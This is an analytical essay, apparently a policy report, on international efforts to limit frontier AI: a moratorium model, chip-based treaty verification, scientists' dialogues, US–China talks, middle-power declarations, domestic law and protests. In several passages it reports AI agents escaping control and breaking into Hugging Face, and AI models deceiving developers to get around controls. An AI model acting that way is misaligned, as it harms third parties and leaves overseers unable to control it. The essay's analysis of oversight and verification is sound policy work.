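The size of the prize is just as uncertain, because nobody knows whether the first superintelligence would give its owner a brief commercial advantage or permanent military dominance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. In the model, near-equality makes racing more tempting for the leader, because either side might win. But if a lead disappears within months, coming first is worth less. With W at 0.3 instead of 1,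 the equal countries would always pause together, and each would pause alone once C reached about 2.

The Environmental Protection Agency's ozone forecasts were uncertain too, but they started from measurements. The moratorium model has no measurements from which to estimate its risk, prize or cost. It can help an official work out what follows from her beliefs about superintelligence, but it gives her little reason to change them.

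The model also makes a pause look more attractive than the ban that campaigners want would be. In the model, a country that pauses runs no risk of its own and may still win, so somebody eventually gets superintelligence safely. Under a real moratorium, the world might go without it for decades, and a country that expected great benefits would count that delay as a loss. The model also leaves out the companies, and an American government deciding whether to pause would be dealing with several of them, all racing one another as well as China.

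Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to serving countries' interests than people assume, which is a more cautious claim than their title suggests. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. The paper cites President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the summits in Britain and Seoul, and the new safety institutes as evidence that governments take the danger more seriously, but Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Its evidence on public opinion is stronger. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

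## Could rival states check an AI agreement, and do scientists connect them?

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country would pause AI development only if its rival paused too in a wide range of cases. Such a country needs a way to catch a rival that cheats. The superpowers left underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban because they could not agree on how to check for them, and negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice about what to leave out.

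### Why most proposals count chips

Governments could count CFCs by the tonne because few companies made them, and air samples gave a rough check on the totals. Seismologists could record an underground explosion from another country. An AI model is harder to check because it is a computer file, which people can copy without producing a measurable substance or a seismic signal. The chips that train it also look the same from outside as chips that forecast the weather.

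An agreement might limit large training runs, stocks of chips, or dangerous uses of existing models. Scher and colleagues think uses are much harder to check than training. In August 2025 they mostly left uses aside because they thought existing models could do little to help build superintelligence. That judgement looks weaker since the summer of 2026, when agents running on models OpenAI had already trained attacked Hugging Face. A limit on new training would not have stopped them.

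Chips are easier to track because frontier training takes thousands of them, at roughly $30,000 each in 2025, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and that three firms make the special memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

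### From the register to the surprise inspection

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 measures a training run by its number of arithmetic operations. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission. Checking would work like this:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and moves it to a declared site. It updates the register every 90 days.
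2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
3. At each site, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the chips, and instruments measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
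4. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any permitted run above 10²² operations in writing before it starts.
5. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a country can request when it suspects cheating, look for sites that nobody declared.

Most of the methods for checking an AI agreement have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras to monitor nuclear material, and the first treaty to reduce American and Soviet long-range weapons led to hundreds of inspections within a few years.

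The draft has two weak points. A council of the United States and China would approve challenge inspections, and its active decisions would need both countries' consent. If that rule covers inspections, either country could veto a search of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto over punishment in 1946. The draft also allows lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, where a government would probably put a secret project, but neither country's armed forces are likely to accept the treaty without that concession.

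### What inspectors could use today

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how ready the technology is. Inspectors could already visit data centres, read electricity meters and examine cloud companies' billing records. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software against deliberate disguise.

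A method for checking a chip's location could be ready fairly soon. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The tools a treaty would need most are still being researched. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that counts operations. Another is a proof of training, for which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and an inspector repeats the calculations between two copies to confirm that the first leads to the second. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. Al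 Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue for building a "pause button" for AI training now but concede that some of its parts are not ready.

Like the black boxes of 1962, on-chip meters would replace some foreign visits with sealed instruments. Ansari also recommends a similar standard of security. The meter need not be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can see that somebody has done so.

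### A hundred chips in a container

Inspectors can only check sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first as the sites got smaller. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

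The table combines their description of hidden sites with the time each would need to reach two possible limits. Like the draft treaty, these times assume that chips do useful work at half their top speed.

| H100 chips | Power | What outsiders could notice | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large building and power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |
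| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites can detect sites with 10,000 chips fairly reliably if nobody is hiding them. The evidence is a single open-source study, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site could disguise its cooling.

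Under the limit of 10²⁴, a site barely detectable by satellite could therefore break the treaty in little more than a day. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same site would need three years to reach. The higher limit is far easier to enforce, but it would allow much more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

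They also suggest starting with the sites inspectors can find. Countries could first declare every site with more than 100,000 chips, then those with more than 10,000, and so on as inspectors improve. The draft compares this to the 1963 test ban. The comparison is fair, but underground testing continued for decades after that treaty, and countries could use the early stages of an AI agreement to hide their smaller sites.

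### Better algorithms shrink the target

A fixed limit on computing also becomes less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of a given ability takes only a third as much computing each year as it did the year before. If a dangerous ability took 100,000 chips today, it would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A site that is hard to hide would shrink to one that could be mistaken for a hospital. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

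Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches the same test scores with less computing than before. That would keep the limit meaningful but make it harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Developers are also learning to train one model across many distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The leading models are much larger.

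Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into training AI with less computing power. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is more feasible than it sounds, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft's commentary that a small group working on a new kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The limits on chips would remain useful only if the research ban worked, and that ban is the part inspectors could check least well.

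Delay makes an AI agreement harder to check. Seismologists got better at detecting underground nuclear tests as their instruments improved, and new meters may similarly help AI inspectors, but the sites they have to find get smaller each year as algorithms improve.

### How long would an agreement last?

Governments would also want to know when they could stop complying with an AI agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms control and environmental agreements, including the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. Their exit terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave.

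Finke suggests limiting AI training for five years. During that time, a new organisation would set out the conditions for relaxing the limit, including how ready countries are for AI that escapes control. If the countries did not accept these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any of them could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is meant to let the others stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

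Governments would probably find Finke's five-year version easier to sign than the draft treaty, which might last for decades, but it would also be easier to wait out. A government that wanted to race again could reject every proposed condition until the five years were over, and Finke acknowledges that companies might spend the time preparing to expand. The plan also does not stop research on algorithms. At the present rate of improvement, the computing needed for a given ability would fall more than 200-fold in five years, so developers could build much more capable models on the day the limit ended, even without new chips.

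### Four meetings of scientists

Engineers from rival countries would have to agree on what counts as proof of compliance, and the unofficial group most likely to help them is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It met in England and Beijing, then in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University, signed the statements from the first three meetings, and that Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. Both men attended the Shanghai meeting.

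In Beijing the participants proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power or deceives its creators. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), went further on enforcement. It asked states to require developers to show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, and it called for independent research on verification. Gardels quotes its suggestion that countries admit to their markets only foreign developers that meet global standards, which resembles the trade rules that helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol. The Shanghai statement was mainly about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

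There is little evidence that officials used these texts, mainly that Chinese officials welcomed the Beijing proposals and that supporters claim the texts had influence. In October 2023, the month of the first meeting, China called for people to keep AI under control, so it is very unlikely to have got the idea from the dialogues.

The Pugwash scientists gained a major advantage when Jerome Wiesner went from their Moscow conference to a job in the White House. Nobody from the AI dialogues is known to have made a similar move. Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, their best-known Western participants, work in Canada. Bengio probably advises more governments than any Pugwash scientist did, but the United States voted against appointing the UN panel that he now co-chairs. His standing in Washington seems closer to the Pugwash group's under Lyndon Johnson than under Kennedy.

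On the Chinese side, Yao works at a leading state university and has met officials, so he may be able to carry a message to Beijing, as Soviet academicians once reported to Moscow. It is less clear how freely he could disagree with his government. The dialogues are also new. American scientists spent years persuading their Soviet colleagues that missile defence was dangerous, while the AI group held four meetings in less than two years.

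### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments also talk to each other directly. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) links to an item of 11 November about the launch of a new dialogue, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and this is weak evidence of what the two governments discussed.

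Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. (The Trump administration uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI in general.) But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government mentioned this in its written statements.

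China's version was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account, but the quotation does not mention military decisions and describes a proposal by Xi, not an agreement.

Trump gave a third version. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had just rejected "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit. The two positions are consistent if he objects to global institutions but not to a private bargain with Xi. Such a bargain would suit neither the UN panel nor the Red Lines campaign.

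The understanding Bessent described would be very hard to check. He spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which are quite different. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision, and no satellite could show whether he read the list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's advice. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

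Neither side has stopped competing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead and that Chinese models were dangerous. Five days after Washington announced the dialogue in September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones.

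The chip controls could also make a later treaty harder to check. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. If it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track nearly all new chips through a handful of foreign companies. He thinks China is many years behind, but on-chip controls might take up to eight years to develop and spread. But a government that wants to enforce export controls has a good reason to pay for location checks that treaty inspectors could later use.

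### Do official talks replace the scientists?

In their reports on the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times, VOA and Rediff do not credit any scientists with helping to bring it about. Scientists could still have played a private role, since news reports rarely trace where a diplomatic idea came from, and much of the evidence for Wiesner's part in the test ban comes from later recollections. But the summer's break-ins are enough to explain why two governments wanted a channel for AI incidents.

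Scientists' meetings and official talks worked together during the nuclear negotiations, although only officials could commit their governments and exchange secret information. The black-box proposal reached both leaders within weeks because their governments were already arguing about inspections. Scientists were also making the case against missile defence before official talks on the subject began in 1969, but it took years to have any effect.

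Officials also choose which subjects to discuss. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes consultations before a global dialogue on AI in 2026. Most groups consulted ranked safety first, and only governments gave top priority to helping countries build their own AI capacity. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth. If outside experts are not involved, talks like these could easily go on for years without discussing verification.

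An unofficial group could do plenty of technical work. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Engineers from both countries could study this error rate in an ordinary data centre, without access to military secrets.

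So official talks probably make the scientists' meetings more useful, provided somebody in each government wants an answer. Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted a test ban, whereas Bessent has described only a narrow military understanding, alongside a race that the United States intends to win. The subject is also more sensitive than seismology. The six scientists in London could discuss how to record an earthquake without revealing anything about how to build a bomb, but an American engineer who explains to Chinese colleagues how to track chips may also be showing them how to evade export controls.

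## What can scientists do while their own government is opposed?

The earlier scientists rarely changed the minds of the officials who opposed them. More often they got help from others with power, such as a foreign government, a court, a city council or a friendlier official, or they kept working until their opponents left office. AI scientists can try all of these approaches, but so far only other governments have been very receptive.

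### Three calls in nine weeks

When the Reagan administration would not stop nuclear testing, American seismologists made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead. AI scientists can turn to many more governments. On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to let qualified outsiders test their models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

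Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The comparison is generous, because the call does not define the thresholds or specify what states should do once they have met. The day after the launch, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

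The Paris Call came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November, partly by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists what each side promised. Developers would publish the known risks of their advanced models, help independent experts test them, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public repository.

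OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero were among the first signatories, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta were not.

Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments there to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). But in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he also described the summit's call as asking them to "begin discussions" on one. A government could easily begin discussions and make little progress toward a framework, and Guterres leaves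 office at the end of December, so he won't be in a position to press them.

| | Norway–Finland call | Paris Call | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count on 23 November | Issued by the hosts, with no known list of supporting governments |
| Legal force | None | None, and no timetable or penalties | None, and no firm funding |
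| United States | Not among the first signatories | Treasury secretary took part, but the government did not sign at the launch | Due to send a senior diplomat, no known commitment |
| China | Not among the first signatories | Did not sign at the launch | Experts due to attend, no known commitment |

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives the figure of 32 states, and Libnanews (2026) noted the lack of a timetable and penalties in Paris. Even the organisers made modest claims for Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters beforehand that the proposed framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, only something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Guterres also wants a fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries build theirs, but the summit's text names no donors, according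 to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

The dates and statements offer little evidence that scientists prompted this activity. Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from people at AI companies. The letter from 400 scientists asking for an international body came out on 13 October, three weeks after 20 countries had proposed exploring one. Bengio has a better claim to credit for the Paris Call, because he took part in the meeting and his organisation signed the text. Its passages on independent testing and loss of control are close to what he has long asked for, but the declaration is not binding.

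### What middle powers could withhold

The governments behind these calls are mostly middle powers, countries other than the United States and China that can influence international rules. They build few of the leading models, but they buy them. In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a country. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off a model in an emergency.

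The Montreal Protocol used its members' markets in a similar way. Whether this would work for AI depends on how much the countries demand. If a developer makes $10 billion of profit a year in countries that demand outside testing, and the testing costs it $1 billion, it will pay for the testing. If the same countries demand that it stop training new models, and it expects to lose $30 billion elsewhere by stopping, it will give up their business instead. Middle powers could plausibly use their markets to obtain testing, incident reports and perhaps Mottley's switch, but a ban on superintelligence would need the United States and China.

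The ozone treaty's members, which included the United States, Japan and the European Community, were also in a stronger position because they could buy refrigerators from one another. A country that shut out the leading AI models might find no equally good alternative. It might also face American retaliation, since Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

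A commentary in The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, suggests that competition between Washington and Beijing for customers gives countries such as India some leverage. An American developer that refuses a test may lose the sale to a Chinese competitor, but this improves safety only if the Chinese company accepts the test. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Buyers who used the competition to get a lower price could easily end up with the less safe product.

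Middle powers could strengthen their position by building a leading model of their own, because a buyer with an alternative can refuse more convincingly. In a November 2025 blueprint, Bengio and others proposed that mid-sized economies develop one jointly, since they would otherwise have to choose "between dependence and weakness" (Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025)). However, the project would add another competitor to a race that Bengio and his colleagues consider dangerous.

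Canada shows that these governments have mixed motives. It is putting $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that it is also putting $1.6 billion into Cohere, a commercial developer. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Norway–Finland call and, two months later, an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). The call and the declaration do not conflict, but a government that depends on Washington for chips will hesitate to turn away American models.

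It may be more useful to take a smaller step, which is for governments to work together on testing AI models. On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers promised to explore closer cooperation on AI, which could include sharing good practice in testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could fairly complain about the cost of 32 governments' separate tests, but would find it much harder to defend refusing a single test that they all accepted.

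### Laws that already apply

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks the international calls are a distraction. He told the news agency AWP that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against computer crime, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

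The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. Developers of the most powerful models sold in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It can also order a model off the European market. None of this requires Washington's consent. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and the model behind July's breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

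State and local governments can act even when the national government is opposed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and Cambridge made the recombinant DNA rules binding on companies. Most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters in California, where a law in effect since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's version takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

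The California law would have helped less in July than it might appear. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

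The federal government could also override state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and five months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed halt to state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress could still replace the state laws with a national one. The mandatory national rules that OpenAI has asked for might be stricter than California's, or weaker and prevent stricter rules.

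In September, protesters asked the city of San Francisco to declare a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Cambridge's council could halt risky experiments because biologists did them in laboratories within the city, whereas San Francisco has the AI companies' offices but not their large data centres.

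### Nobody to sue

The environmental lawyers who sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 could rely on the Clean Air Act, which allowed citizens to go to court if the agency neglected a duty to regulate. No federal law requires an American agency to regulate frontier AI, so there is no such duty for a court to enforce. California's frontier AI law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

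The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it chooses its cases, and American courts rarely order an agency to bring one. In September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The inquiry may still help scientists, because the FTC can demand internal documents that outside evaluators cannot.

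Spielkamp's idea of prosecuting executives faces a different obstacle. The main American computer-crime law targets people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI's leaders apparently did not know what their agents were doing. Hugging Face could more easily have sued for damages.

These gaps weaken his case for relying on existing law, but his complaint about diplomacy is partly fair, because politicians can sign a declaration instead of passing a law. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News he had nothing against the Paris text but Canada also needed regulators to follow it up. When reporters asked the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading internationally, he cited its domestic legislation, including planned rules on chatbots.

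In the ozone campaign, domestic and international pressure reinforced each other. DuPont wanted a treaty partly because a lawsuit had convinced its managers to expect strict American rules. An AI developer that faces different demands from California, New York and Brussels has a similar reason to want one international standard. Domestic and international work therefore need not compete, except for people's time. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton live in Canada and have little influence over American voters, so international work suits them. An American scientist who can get a meeting with a senator or a California legislator may well do more good there than in Bridgetown.

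### One hundred and fifty people outside OpenAI

Public pressure worked early in the ozone campaign, when many shoppers gave up aerosol sprays. Protests against AI have been much smaller. The main group, Stop the AI Race, follows Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025. By his own count, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March 2026. Reports of the July turnout range from just over 200 (Hindustan Times, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*) to about 400 (Financial Express 2026, *Stop AI Race*). A September march drew "dozens" according to one report and about two dozen according to another (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

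On 14 November, five days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. The group had announced rallies in about 20 cities. In the summer, it had asked the chief executive of each leading developer to promise a pause if all the others paused too. By November, it wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence. Trump instead rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen.

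Turnout at marches is a poor measure of what the public thinks. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence held back until it is shown to be safe. But agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort, and signing a statement takes only a little more. Far more people have signed the institute's statement on superintelligence than have joined a march.

The ozone campaign also gave people something easy to do. Shoppers could buy roll-on deodorant instead of aerosol spray, and this hurt the aerosol industry within months. Cancelling a chatbot subscription would do much less, because businesses buy many of the AI agents that worry scientists most. Protesters have tried to reach people with more influence by urging OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit. In October another group demonstrated outside OpenAI for a freeze on rapid AI development and better rules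 from Congress (KQED, *Freeze AI Now* (2026)). Legislators probably have more reason than Sam Altman to listen to voters, but only if many more voters demonstrate or write to them.

### Friends in office, now or later

Jerome Wiesner under Kennedy and George Shultz under Reagan did more for the earlier causes than any petition. The closest equivalent on AI is the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, though the resemblance is weak. He took part in Macron's meeting and talked to a Chinese vice-premier about an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but he also wants the United States to win the race. Any official would find it awkward to help the scientists openly, because Trump still calls the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune.

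Bessent needs a definition of an AI incident, which scientists can supply. VOA reported that three people briefed on the talks had told Reuters the channel was not yet working in mid-November. The Tribune points out that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, while nobody has agreed on what counts as an AI incident. Engineers could write that definition without asking Bessent to accept any limit on American companies.

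Another option is to wait for a change of leadership. The ozone talks improved after Anne Gorsuch left the Environmental Protection Agency in 1983, but Pugwash lost influence when Johnson succeeded Kennedy. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If some ability of the leading models doubles every four months, it will be about 90 times greater by then. A few lost years mattered less for ozone, because CFCs did their damage over decades. Ozone scientists also used the time to produce an international assessment, and by 1986 officials could take it into the negotiations. AI scientists who expect nothing from this administration can still prepare test methods and draft laws for the next one.

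### Advisers and campaigners

Scientists who advise officials in private usually have to keep quiet about it, and those who campaign may not be asked for advice again. The Pugwash organisers, for example, worried that Bertrand Russell's reputation would lose them letters of recommendation from senators.

The best evidence for quiet work on AI comes from talks that the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University have held since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander write that these talks helped prepare a meeting between the American and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks may have contributed to that agreement, but MacCarthy and Schonander favour such talks, and the Biden administration was already willing to meet. Pugwash also had its best results with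 a president who wanted what it offered.

Access can also make people cautious, as the investigators from METR and Redwood Research admitted about their own report on the July breach.

Bengio's career suggests that campaigning harms scientists' standing with governments less than advisers fear, at least when those governments are friendly. He has signed nearly every major statement, and in the autumn of 2026 he still spoke at the UN Security Council and joined Macron's meeting, while Canada paid for his research. It is harder to tell whether campaigning has hurt him in Washington. The United States objected to the UN panel he co-chairs because of the UN's mandate, not because of him.

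The value of access also varies from one government to another. Anthropic and OpenAI have far better access in Washington than any professor, and both asked for stricter rules in September without changing the president's mind. A scientist who stays silent to keep an occasional meeting with officials is probably giving up more than she gets. Silence makes more sense for the few specialists who might work on the incident channel, because an official negotiating a definition with Beijing will not want a colleague who publicly denounces him.

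In the ozone campaign, environmental lawyers sued the government while NASA scientists helped write the assessment that the government's negotiators relied on. AI scientists could divide campaigning and assessment in the same way, but the person who leads their main assessments is currently also their best-known campaigner.
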